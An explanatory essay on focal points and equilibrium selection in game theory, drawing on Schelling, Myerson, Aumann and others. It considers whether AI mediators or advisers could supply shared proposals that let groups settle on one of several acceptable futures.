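# AI as a Source of Focal Points for Choosing Among Acceptable Futures

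## Focal points and why a suggestion can be self-fulfilling

In game theory, a focal point is an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. He used it to explain how people who cannot talk to each other can still meet in the same place or divide a sum of money the same way. Economists and philosophers have since used it to explain property, political authority and everyday conventions.

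People who must share a future may find several futures acceptable, meaning that everyone prefers each of them to what would happen without an agreement. They may still have no agreed reason to pick one. On one view, they then need a shared focal point more than a correct answer, and an AI system's proposal could provide it. This view has no founding text. It draws on law, philosophy, recent AI research and, above all, game theory, which is the source of the claim that a mere suggestion can give people a reason to follow it.

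Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, illustrates that claim with a game. Strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each privately writes down one player's name. If all the names match, everybody gets $100, except the person named, who gets $200. If even one name differs, nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, puts a big shiny crown on one player's head, and leaves.

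Suppose Ana wears the crown and Ben does not. Ben would most like everyone to write "Ben", since that would earn him $200. But if he expects the others to write "Ana", writing "Ana" earns him $100 and writing any other name earns him nothing. Ana's choice is easier, because the same match pays her $200. Everyone else is in Ben's position and can reason the same way. So if all the players expect "Ana", each has a reason to write it, and the expectation comes true when they do.

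Ben can do better by writing "Ana" even if he isn't certain the others will. A match on his own name would pay him twice as much, so he only needs to think the others are more than twice as likely to agree on her as on him. Before the crown arrived, he had no reason to think so. Ten players who wrote names at random would all match about once in a billion tries.

In game theory, "everyone writes Ana" is an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by departing alone. "Everyone writes Ben" is another, and there is one for every other name in the circle. A coordination game has several stable outcomes like these, and each party does better by matching its choice to the others' choices. The usual example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where hardly anyone minds which side is chosen. In the crown game, however, each player would rather be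 the one named. That makes it a mixed-motive game, in which the parties all want to avoid a mismatch but prefer different stable outcomes.

The crown can influence the players only because the game has several equilibria. Myerson changes the payoffs so that each player earns $100 every time anybody writes that player's name. Now Ben adds $100 to his winnings by writing "Ben", whatever the others do, and gains nothing by writing "Ana". The only equilibrium left is for everyone to write their own name, so a crown can't change what they write.

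Myerson notes that in a culture whose leaders carry a special staff, the players might instead all name the one holding the staff and ignore the crown. A correct answer may also be a focal point, if one exists and everybody can recognise it. In another of Myerson's games, three players each press "Yes" or "No", and each earns $100 for pressing the same button as at least one other player. They see a picture and are asked whether it shows Abraham Lincoln. We can expect them to answer truthfully, even though three false answers would earn them just as much.

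### What makes an option stand out

Schelling tried matching puzzles on friends, students and others, in what he called an unscientific sample. In the best known, you have to meet somebody in New York City. You haven't agreed where to go and can't communicate, and you know only that the other person has the same instructions. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon when asked to guess the time as well.

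Grand Central has no special merit as a meeting place, and its popularity as an answer probably reflects who was asked. Many respondents were students in New England. Schelling later explained to Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that in the 1950s most of the men there attended men's colleges and most of the women women's colleges. Couples needed somewhere to meet, and they met at the clock at Grand Central. This reliance on shared experience is one reason to ask whether the options that stand out to people also stand out to language models, which researchers now test in coordination games.

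A focal point often needs to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling also gave people maps and asked them to find each other after parachuting into the area. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. A crossroads may be just as noticeable as a house, but "go to the crossroads" doesn't identify a single place when there are several.

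Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished three ways an option can stand out. An option has primary salience for you if it comes to your mind first, as a tulip might when someone asks you to name a flower. It has secondary salience if you expect it to come to other people's minds first, as a rose would if you thought of a tulip but supposed most people think of a rose. It has Schelling salience if it follows from a rule that itself stands out as a way for people to match their choices. "Take the first one" is such a rule, and it can lead people to an answer that hardly anyone would have thought of unprompted.

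To tell these apart, the researchers asked two groups the same open questions. One group could answer however they wished. People in the other group were told to try to give the same answer as a partner chosen at random from the room, whose identity they would never learn. *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) reproduces the leading answers. The last column below is the sum of the squares of the listed shares, which is a minimum for how often two people drawn at random from the same group would agree.

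| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match | Two people agree, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3% | 16%, rising to 47% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1% | 2%, rising to 39% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% | 27%, rising to 42% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4% | 3%, rising to 21% |

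People clearly choose differently when they are trying to match, and they are good at it, but it is harder to say how they do it. Rose could win because everyone expects everyone else to think of roses, so the flower question is little help. Red's win over blue suggests that people do more than guess what others would think of first, but the two colors were close in the free group, and people may have misjudged which was more popular. The number question provides the strongest evidence. Only 4.5% of the free group wrote 1, and anyone who tried to match by guessing what others would think of first should have written 7. Yet 1 won easily, presumably because counting starts there. Decades earlier, two-fifths of Schelling's respondents had also chosen 1.

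None of these people cared which answer they settled on. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews experiments in which people do care, and the results are less encouraging. In a 2008 experiment by Crawford and colleagues, players chose between options labelled X and Y. When any match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, which implies that two random players would match 64% of the time. The researchers then added ten cents to one player's payoff for matching on X and to the other's for matching on Y. The matching rate dropped to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins.

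Players coordinated better in Schelling's own biased games than in the later experiment. In one of his games, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while matching on tails reversed the prizes. Sixteen of the 22 As chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 Bs, who were thereby accepting the smaller prize. These are small numbers from an informal survey, and I would put more weight on the later experiment. But a letter printed beside an option is a weak cue, and laboratory tests of third-party suggestions are a better guide to what an explicit proposal can do.

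### Is it rational to follow a focal point?

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued in 1989 that salience by itself gives a rational person no reason to act. As Geurts summarises the argument, Ben should write "Ana" only if he has reason to believe the others will. They should write it only if they have reason to believe that he and the rest will, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces this kind of regress through a couple looking for each other in a department store. By the fifth step, one spouse needs expectations about the other's expectations about expectations, and neither yet has a reason to go to any particular floor.

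I think Gilbert is right that the regress never produces a reason by itself, but it only needs a small push from outside. Suppose a few people in the circle don't reason strategically and just write the name that catches their eye. Players who expect this will lean towards the crowned name, players who expect that will lean further, and the group coordinates on it. Geurts makes the related argument that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict for people, and that a sensible person takes other people's limits into account.

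A more ambitious response would be to find a rule that selects one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone, so that cues such as crowns and railway stations become irrelevant. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten spent years on such a rule and published it in 1988. Schelling had already objected, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, that any theorist could regard his own selection rule as self-enforcing once everybody accepted it. The rule would then work for the same reason the crown does, because each player expects the others to go along with it.

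### Which suggestions people have reason to follow

A suggestion is a focal point that somebody creates on purpose. Schelling imagines a department store with a conspicuous sign proposing that separated customers meet at the information booth. A couple who see it know where to meet, even if both would have preferred the café, because no other place is equally conspicuous.

Robert Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives a precise account of which suggestions can work like this. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of recommendations that each party wants to follow if the others follow theirs. The pattern may involve chance. Write *p(a, b)* for the probability that the recommendations are *a* to you and *b* to the other player, and *u(a, b)* for your payoff if you both comply. Then for every action *a* that you might be told to take, and every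 alternative *a′*, the following must hold:

Σ_b *p(a, b)* × [*u(a, b)* − *u(a′, b)*] ≥ 0

The sum is over everything the other player might have been told. The condition means that, whatever you are recommended to do, you cannot do better on average by ignoring the recommendation, and the same must be true of the other player.

Suppose a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. One venue is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, the other is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and going to different places is worth 0 to both. They toss a coin to decide. If it lands on his preferred venue, she still goes, because joining him there is worth 1 to her and going elsewhere alone is worth 0. Over many evenings, each averages 1.5.

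The same approach fails in Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, but if only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Flipping a coin to decide who cooperates and who defects would give each player an average of 3, which is better than mutual cooperation. But the player told to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, and so has a reason to defect however wise or popular the proposer is.

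Recommendations can also be private, which sometimes helps. In another of Aumann's games, two players each decide whether to yield or press on. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both press on, they get nothing. A mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and tells each player only their own part. Someone told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction, so obeying is worth 4 on average and disobeying 3.5. Someone told to press on knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 by complying instead of 6. Each player averages 5, more than both could average under any public lottery over the game's ordinary equilibria. Neither player sees the other's message, but they must share an understanding of how the mediator chooses.

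For an ordinary public suggestion, there are two conditions. It must point to an equilibrium, and everyone must know that everyone has seen it.

The equilibrium can be a bad one. Myerson describes two islands whose inhabitants meet in pairs and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each and two aggressive people get 20 each. When they differ, the aggressive one gets 40 and the friendly one gets 0. People on one island expect friendliness, people on the other expect aggression, and each expectation is self-sustaining. Someone on the aggressive island who is friendly alone drops from 20 to 0. A leader whom everyone heeds could move the whole island to the better equilibrium, provided the plan is an equilibrium. If it isn't, people will gain by departing from it and the leader's urging will fail.

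Being friendly on that island is the better choice only if you think the chance that the person you meet will be friendly is above two-thirds. Suppose you hear a proposal that everyone be friendly from tomorrow. If you suspect that your neighbour missed it, staying aggressive is still better. The same is true if you are sure she heard it but think she doubts that you did, because then she has reason to stay aggressive herself.

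The relevant idea here is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of students who each arrive in class already knowing that the instructor will be late, though each might think she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, they learn nothing new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know too. Whether coordination requires the endless series is debatable. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) warns against confusing that technical notion with the looser one of public information, and it would be odd if people had to complete an infinite chain of reasoning to coordinate on something as simple as meeting for lunch.

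One of Schelling's puzzles shows how little it may take in practice for a suggestion to be self-fulfilling. One man has lost $16 and another has found it. They have argued about the reward, and now each must write down a claim without further discussion. If the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. A respected mediator separately suggests to each man that the owner claim $11 and the finder $5. He tells the owner that he will make the same suggestion to the finder, and tells the finder that he has already made it to the owner. Then he leaves without waiting for an answer. Eight people played the owner and seven played the finder, and all fifteen wrote down the mediator's figures.

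## The view that agreeing matters more than finding the best future

Schelling's mediator proposed $5 as the reward for finding $16 without showing that it was the right amount. He didn't need to, because each man preferred almost any split to getting nothing and lacked only a way to know which split the other would write down.

The view that agreeing matters more than finding the best future applies the same thought to much larger choices. People can often rule out the bad futures by reasoning together. If several futures remain, people may lose more by failing to agree on one than by accepting somebody else's favourite. The argument depends on whether the reasons people share can leave more than one future acceptable, and on how much harm a group suffers by staying divided.

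### How reasons can run out

A choice is underdetermined when the reasons that all parties accept do not single out one option. A tie is the simplest case. You have no reason to take one can of soup from the shelf instead of the identical can beside it, though you do have a reason to take one of them. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking in a 1977 paper and distinguished it from choosing. Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that you choose when a preference for one option decides what you take, and pick when your preferences are symmetrical and so can't decide it.

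*The Concept of Picking* adds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Someone faced with identical cans can justify taking one, but not taking that one rather than another. Similarly, a group that has to settle on a future may have an excellent reason to settle, even if it has no reason to prefer the future it settles on.

Unlike soup cans, two futures can differ in almost everything people care about, as a country of small self-governing towns would from a country of great cities. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argued that ordinary decision theory mainly fits medium-sized decisions, and that very big and very small ones need separate treatment. So anyone who thinks a choice of futures can be underdetermined has to explain how options can differ greatly and still leave us without a reason to prefer one.

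Ruth Chang (2017) offers an explanation in *Hard Choices*. An option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor equally good. For example, you might taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and find that neither tastes better. If they were equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet, because a small improvement always breaks a tie. But you may well find that the pie with cream is clearly better than the pie without it, and still no better than the sorbet. In that case, the original pie and the sorbet were not equally good.

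Chang concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Unlike equally good options, options on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either of them. She thinks this is typical of options that are very different in kind but broadly similar in overall value, such as a career in law and a career in philosophy.

The choice between two futures would be much more likely to stay underdetermined if they were on a par than if they were exactly tied. Any small discovery in favour of one would break a tie, so it would be sensible to keep looking. If the futures are on a par, a group could improve one of them slightly and still have no reason to prefer it.

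Not everyone accepts parity. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses three other explanations of why it is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative: there may be an answer that we don't know, the two may not be comparable, or "more creative" may be too vague to give an answer. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that one of Chang's arguments for parity relies on the vagueness of "comparable with".

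Even if no two futures are on a par, shared reasons can fail to single one out, because two futures may be incomparable or it may be vague which is better. Only ignorance would be a serious problem, because if one future is better and we don't know which, more research might find the answer. Chang replies that you are the authority on what tastes better to you, so your difficulty choosing between the desserts can't come from missing information. That is less convincing for futures, since nobody has the same authority over how good a society's future would be. She also argues that we can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither of two options is better, but she accepts that this gets harder as the stakes rise.

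Her account also counts against picking a future at random. She thinks it is irrational to flip a coin between options on a par, because they aren't equally good. In her view, you should either commit to one or drift into one. Committing to an option means putting yourself behind something it offers, which gives you a new reason to choose it.

This advice is for a single person, and commitment could make things worse for a group, because people who commit to different futures will each have a new reason to hold out. A proposal that everyone notices might help by giving them all the same thing to commit to. Anyone who merely went along with it would be drifting, which Chang also counts as rational. She doesn't apply her account to groups in this way, but the extension seems natural.

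However a group settles on a future, it should be wary of reopening the question. Chang (2005) describes a trap in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that the same desserts can illustrate. You choose the sorbet over the pie with cream, which is reasonable because they are on a par. Then someone offers to swap your sorbet for plain pie, and you accept because those are on a par too. You now have plain pie when you could have had pie with cream. Chang concludes that your earlier choice limits what you can reasonably do later.

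A group can also face an underdetermined choice when none of its members does. One person may put security first and another liberty, and each may be able to rank every future from best to worst. If both principles are reasonable, the reasons they share won't decide between their rankings. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four things people can do when their reasons fail to single out an option: pick, randomise, defer or judge. Any of these will let one shopper choose a soup. But if several shoppers have to end up with the same kind, picking or randomising alone will be little use.

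### Three groups and five plans

Suppose three groups share a valley and need a single plan for it. Each privately backs one plan, and a plan goes ahead only if all three back it. These are the payoffs:

| Plan | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Q | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| S | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| T | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| No match | 2 | 2 | 2 |

P, Q, R and S are all acceptable, since each gives every group more than 2. They are also equilibria. If everyone expects Q, for example, group A would still rather have P, but backing P alone would leave it with 2 instead of 6. T is neither acceptable nor an equilibrium, even though A and B like it better than any other plan and a majority vote would choose it. It gives C only 1, so C does better by backing anything else.

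Suppose the groups have ruled out T, and each picks at random from the other four plans. B and C each have a one in four chance of backing the same plan as A, so all three match 1 time in 16. A match is worth 7 to each group on average, so each can expect 2 + (7 − 2)/16, or about 2.31. If they all back the same one of the four plans, every group gets at least 6.

If each group works out which of the four plans is best for itself instead of picking at random, they will back P, Q and R and get 2 each. That outcome is also stable, because no group can produce a match by switching alone. Looking for the greatest total benefit doesn't help either, since all five plans, even T, add up to 21.

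Holding out for your favourite future is a poor bet unless you are confident that the others will give way. Suppose A can accept Q and be sure of 6, or insist on P and get 9 if the others give way and 2 if they don't. Insisting is the better bet only if A thinks they are more than 4/7 (about 57%) likely to give way. B and C can make the same calculation about their own favourites, and the three groups can't all be right to be that confident.

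The example favours the view partly because the acceptable plans are so close in value. For each group, the best of the four plans is only 3 better than the worst, while the worst is 4 better than no match. Critics deny that real futures are this close in value.

### Doesn't equality already settle it?

Three sensible groups looking at the table would probably all back S without anyone proposing it, because it is the only plan that gives them all the same, so it stands out like the single house on Schelling's map. They would still be using equality as a focal point, since S is no better than P, Q or R in total.

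Equality is less help when people disagree about how to measure it. Each group gets 2 without a match, so S gives gains of 5, 5 and 5, while P gives 7, 4 and 4. A might object that a point is worth only half as much to A as to the others. With A's gains halved, S gives 2.5, 5 and 5, and P gives 3.5, 4 and 4. P, A's favourite, is then the closest to equal and does the most for whoever gains least. B and C can make similar objections in favour of Q and R, and nothing in the table shows who is right.

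There is a bargaining rule that avoids this dispute. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that people choose the option with the largest product of gains. S scores 125 on this rule, and P, Q and R score 112 each. Halving A's gains halves every score, so S still wins. But the groups would first have to agree to use Nash's rule, and it has rivals. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, compare four well-known rules:

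| Rule | What it aims for | Ignores changes in one party's units | Ignores irrelevant alternatives | Never makes anyone worse off when an option improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of gains | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each party could gain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whoever gains least | No | Yes | Yes |
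| Utilitarian | The largest total | No | Yes | No |

All four rules are impartial, and none selects an outcome that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off. But no rule has all three properties in the table, so reasonable people can prefer different rules.

The groups may also have unequal claims. If A has twice as many people as B or C, equal gains for each group give each person in A half as much as each person in B or C. If C built the dam that every plan depends on, it may expect a larger share. A group that accepts equality as an ideal can still reject S for reasons like these.

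Sometimes there is no equal plan. Without S, the groups would face three plans that are mirror images of one another, like the crossroads on Schelling's map. A fair lottery over P, Q and R would give each group an average of 7, which is as good as S. Stastny and colleagues note that in a symmetrical game between two players, every impartial rule selects something like this lottery, provided both players can see the same coin. In asymmetrical games, impartial rules can select different outcomes, and people most need some other way to converge.

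### Justice as a way of selecting equilibria

Equality is only one idea of what people owe each other. Myerson argues that justice in general can influence selfish people by selecting among equilibria. He begins with the economist Kaushik Basu's question of why a visitor who is in town for one day pays the taxi driver after getting out of the cab. If she pays because she thinks the driver will fight her for the money, why doesn't the driver use the same threat against pedestrians?

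To model this, Myerson supposes that $20 has fallen on the ground between the driver and the passenger, and that nobody else is around. Each can claim the money or leave. If both claim it, they fight, which costs each of them $1. The driver's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Passenger claims | Passenger leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Driver claims | −1, −1 | 20, 0 |
| Driver leaves | 0, 20 | 0, 0 |

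If the passenger expects the driver to claim, she does better to leave with nothing than to claim and lose $1. If the driver expects her to leave, he should claim. So "driver claims, passenger leaves" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. In a third equilibrium, both act at random. If the other person leaves with probability *p*, claiming is worth 20*p* − (1 − *p*) dollars on average, and leaving is worth 0. These are equal when *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If each person leaves with that probability, neither can do better by changing.

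The random equilibrium is especially wasteful if the fight can continue. Suppose each minute of conflict costs each person $1, and after each minute they can decide again whether to leave. If each leaves with probability 0.048 every time, the fight lasts 9.76 minutes on average and costs them about $19.50 in total. There is a 0.024 chance that they leave at the same moment and nobody gets the money, which reduces the prize's expected value to about $19.50, the same as the average cost of the fight.

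A shared idea of justice lets them avoid this. The passenger owes her fare, so both expect the driver to claim the $20, and he does. On the next street, a similar driver meets a pedestrian who has just dropped $20, and both expect her to claim it. The options and payoffs are the same on both streets, but the past is different, and it affects what these selfish people do because each expects the other to act on it. Myerson thinks a good upbringing is useful because it teaches people to expect justice, whether or not it teaches them to love it.

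He extends the game to an island whose inhabitants meet in random pairs every day and find a prize each time. If they always play the random equilibrium, each averages nothing. They could instead divide up the island and let each person claim any prize found on her own land. With a $20 prize, someone who has half her meetings on her own land and half on the other person's would average $10 a day. The exact boundaries hardly matter, as long as everybody knows where they are.

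Unclear boundaries can cause a lot of harm, though. In another of Myerson's examples, two neighbours divide a field at an old fence, and a fruit bush grows through it. They may fight over the bush every day, because each expects that giving it up would lead the other to claim the whole field.

These models support the view that people can gain a great deal from agreeing on an arbitrary rule, but they also show that people can agree on a terrible one. The islanders might all expect a certain bully to claim everything, or expect upper-class people to claim whenever they meet someone from a lower class. The losers would still do better to leave than to fight. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu makes the related point that an outcome can be "obnoxious" even if no change could benefit anyone without harming someone else.

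Limiting the choice to acceptable futures gives only partial protection. A person who always gives way to the bully gets 0, but she would also average 0 by fighting. If the bully paid her one dollar to leave, that would be acceptable to her in the sense used here.

The rule that people agree on also affects what they produce. Myerson adds a stage in which one person can invest to make the prize more valuable. If both people expect the one who didn't invest to claim the prize whatever happens, the investor has no reason to invest. Similarly, few people would drive taxis in a city where passengers always kept the fare. A good rule has to depend on who did what, and a group that cared only about agreeing could easily choose a rule that left everyone poorer.

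Myerson compares such models to fables. The models show that selfish people could sustain justice through shared expectations, but not that this is why people behave justly. Many passengers, for example, presumably pay because they think they should.

### Why greater intelligence might not help

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that smarter people, or smarter AI systems, might still fail to work out which future to share. He gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments that both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe nearly started one. He doubts that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid it.

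His argument is easier to see in a smaller case. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, and they can't talk or toss a coin first. However well they reason, each can conclude only that they should go wherever the other goes.

The friends might look for a principle to settle the matter. But different principles favour different friends, so agreeing on one is another mixed-motive coordination problem. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down".

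Intelligent agents may also have good reasons to turn down a poor offer. An agent that always rejects unfair terms is harder to exploit, so an AI system might learn to do this in training or copy it from people. If two such systems have different ideas of fairness, they could end up in a conflict that both would have preferred to avoid.

People's ideas of fairness vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Torges cites work by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who found that average offers were usually 42–48% among Western university students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most of the studies he cites on play between cultures found that people cooperated less with players from other cultures than with players from their own. He considers this weak evidence, because people may just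 distrust strangers.

Torges concedes that advanced agents might be reasonable enough to find a rule they can all live with, but he denies that we can count on it, since developers may not train their systems to reason that way. Intelligence does help with parts of the problem. Smarter groups would see sooner that C will never back T, and would be better at predicting what others will notice. But to stop the regress of principles, they need an expectation they already share, and even very intelligent groups may not have one if they don't know each other.

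### Agents that learned different rules

Stastny and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure in 2021 with simple agents that learned by trial and error. They had in mind companies that separately train AI systems to negotiate for them without first agreeing on how the systems should bargain.

One test game was an asymmetric version of the concert problem, which the agents played repeatedly. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they differ, they get nothing. The utilitarian rule favours Bach, for a total of 5 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. Nash's rule favours tossing a coin, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three rules are impartial, but a utilitarian player and an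 egalitarian one will choose different concerts every time and get nothing.

In a more complicated game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by stepping on them together, which benefited one agent more than the other. Each could collect other coins alone. Under the utilitarian rule, they should always go for the joint coins, while fairer rules let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin for itself. For comparison, the researchers used a repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, both of which have one obvious way to cooperate.

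The researchers trained the agents with two kinds of algorithm. Under one, an agent took into account how its partner was learning. The other was a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent followed the behaviour that was best under either a utilitarian rule or one that penalised inequality, and punished partners who departed from that behaviour. The researchers then paired agents with the partners they had trained with and with partners from separate training runs.

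In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when both partners had learned the same rule and much worse when they had learned different ones. The researchers scored each pair by whichever rule made its result look best, so pairs with low scores had done badly by every rule the researchers used. In the coin game, some tit-for-tat agents mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

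As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. They gave each tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable rules. If its partner seemed to be following a different rule, the agent drew again from its set, and it punished only behaviour that it classed as real cheating. This significantly improved cooperation even when only one agent in a pair was adaptive. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

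Flexible agents did better because they didn't insist on the rule they started with, which is roughly what the view recommends to people. But stubborn partners can exploit them. Suppose the player who prefers Bach will accept either the utilitarian or the egalitarian rule, and meets a partner who will accept only the egalitarian one. They end up at Stravinsky, and the flexible player gets 2 instead of 4. Anyone who expects a flexible partner therefore has a reason to be stubborn, and two stubborn players get nothing. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, and their method doesn't remove it.

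The experiments are poor evidence of how often today's AI systems would fail to agree. The agents had no human culture to draw on. Current language models learn from much of the same human writing and can talk to each other, so they may find a common rule more easily. On the other hand, each agent knew its partner's payoffs, whereas real negotiators can lie about what they want.

Torges suggests that AI developers might do better to agree on these matters before their systems have to bargain. The developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour them, so the choice looks to them more like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Their better-informed successors could work out what they would lose under each arrangement and bargain harder. The three groups in the valley could likewise benefit from settling on a plan before learning which of them it favoured. But they might then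 also fail to notice that T would leave one of them worse off than having no plan.

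## The view that an AI should make the common proposal

Whether the three groups in the valley settle on a plan early or late, they need a way to bring one plan to everyone's attention. Myerson describes several in his fable about the island where people meet in pairs over a prize only one of them can take. Customs of land ownership settle many of these meetings, but some take place where nobody clearly owns the land.

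The islanders could hold an assembly to agree on rules for more cases. When no rule applies, two people could ask a third to arbitrate, even if he can't enforce his decision. If he tells Ana to claim a $20 prize and Ben to leave, both have a reason to do as he says, as long as each expects the other to.

An arbitrator who wants to be fair could toss a coin, which would give each person $10 on average. But the loser might demand another arbitrator and another toss. Myerson suggests an oracle would avoid this if the islanders all believed that a spirit answers through some unpredictable process and won't take the same question twice. The islanders could also recognise a leader who announces every morning who should claim in each of the day's meetings. The leader could be the eldest islander, the tallest, the one with the loudest voice or the winner of a chess tournament. Any of them would do,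 because each islander wants to follow whoever the others follow.

An AI system could do the same job if people expected one another to follow its proposals. Myerson doesn't discuss AI, and his game gives no reason to prefer an AI to the tallest islander, since everyone already knows the options. The case for an AI rests on harder choices, in which people don't know all the options or what others would accept. The last column of this table extends the fable to such choices.

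| Method on the island | What the islanders must share | What an AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership customs | Knowledge of the boundaries | Suggestions for cases the customs don't cover |
| Assembly | Knowledge of the rules it ratifies | A hearing for thousands of people, and one draft to ratify |
| Arbitrator | An understanding of who arbitrates | A search through many possible settlements |
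| Coin toss | Acceptance of a single toss | A list of acceptable options to draw from |
| Oracle | Belief that it answers only once | Reasons that people can examine |
| Leader | An understanding of who leads | Detailed proposals, open to everyone at once |

The groups in the valley had only five plans to consider, and they knew everyone's payoffs. Real groups have to discover the possible plans and their payoffs. A sixth plan that gave each group 8 would be better for all of them than S, but they could choose it only if somebody thought of it.

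Finding out what people want can also take a long time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Experts, patients and advocates argued about how to weigh age, urgency and time on the waiting list, and took 20 years to settle on a formula with ten variables.

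An AI can talk to everyone at once, but somebody would still have to publish its recommendation to make it a focal point. If the AI recommended S to each group privately, no group would know that the others had heard the same thing.

### Facilitators, mediators and advisers

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible AI facilitator for groups of 3 to 300 people. It would talk briefly and privately with each person, map where they agree and disagree, and do background research. It would then circulate a summary for correction and propose a statement or a next step. People would approve the proposal or complain about it, and the facilitator would keep revising it to win as much support as possible.

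For negotiations, Forethought suggests giving each party its own AI delegate, with a neutral AI mediator between them. The mediator could hear confidential information from every side and search for a deal without sharing it. In the valley, Group A might be willing to accept S but afraid to admit it, in case the others then pushed for a plan that gave A only 6. If all three groups told the mediator what they could accept, it could propose S without revealing what else each would have accepted.

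The mediator would still have to name a plan. A very cautious mediator might report only whether any deal is possible, so that a failed negotiation would not reveal any group's position. But the groups in the valley could learn that a deal was possible and still back P, Q and R.

Forethought considers the facilitator fairly feasible with current technology. It is less optimistic about high-stakes negotiation, which would need better security than anyone can now provide. It also accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and that people could use such tools to collude. It argues that AI could make good deals easier to find. It mentions equilibria when describing software for predicting a constitution's effects, but it doesn't argue that a proposal works by becoming a focal point.

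Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, comes closer to that argument without using the term. He imagines that everyone has an AI adviser with reliable methods of reasoning, and that the advisers share enough of those methods to trust one another's conclusions. If an uncontrolled race to build more powerful AI is dangerous, the advisers will tell people so, and people will know that everyone else is hearing it from an equally good source. Goldhaber thinks this common knowledge could set off a "preference cascade" strong enough to stop the race.

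His advisers would coordinate people as the picture of Lincoln coordinated Myerson's players, by directing them all to the truth. This doesn't help if the shared reasons don't favour any of P, Q, R and S, because honest advisers will say so and the groups will still not know which plan to expect. The advisers would need to share a rule for breaking ties as well as a standard of evidence.

Goldhaber also worries that advisers might reinforce what their users already believe. In the valley, A's adviser might then recommend P, B's adviser Q and C's adviser R, and each group would get 2. One system that everyone consults avoids this problem, but it makes people depend much more on whoever runs it.

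### From private opinions to one statement

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published results from an AI mediator that they had built and tested. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure that takes about 15 minutes for each question:

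1. Five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from their opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and everyone sees the winner.
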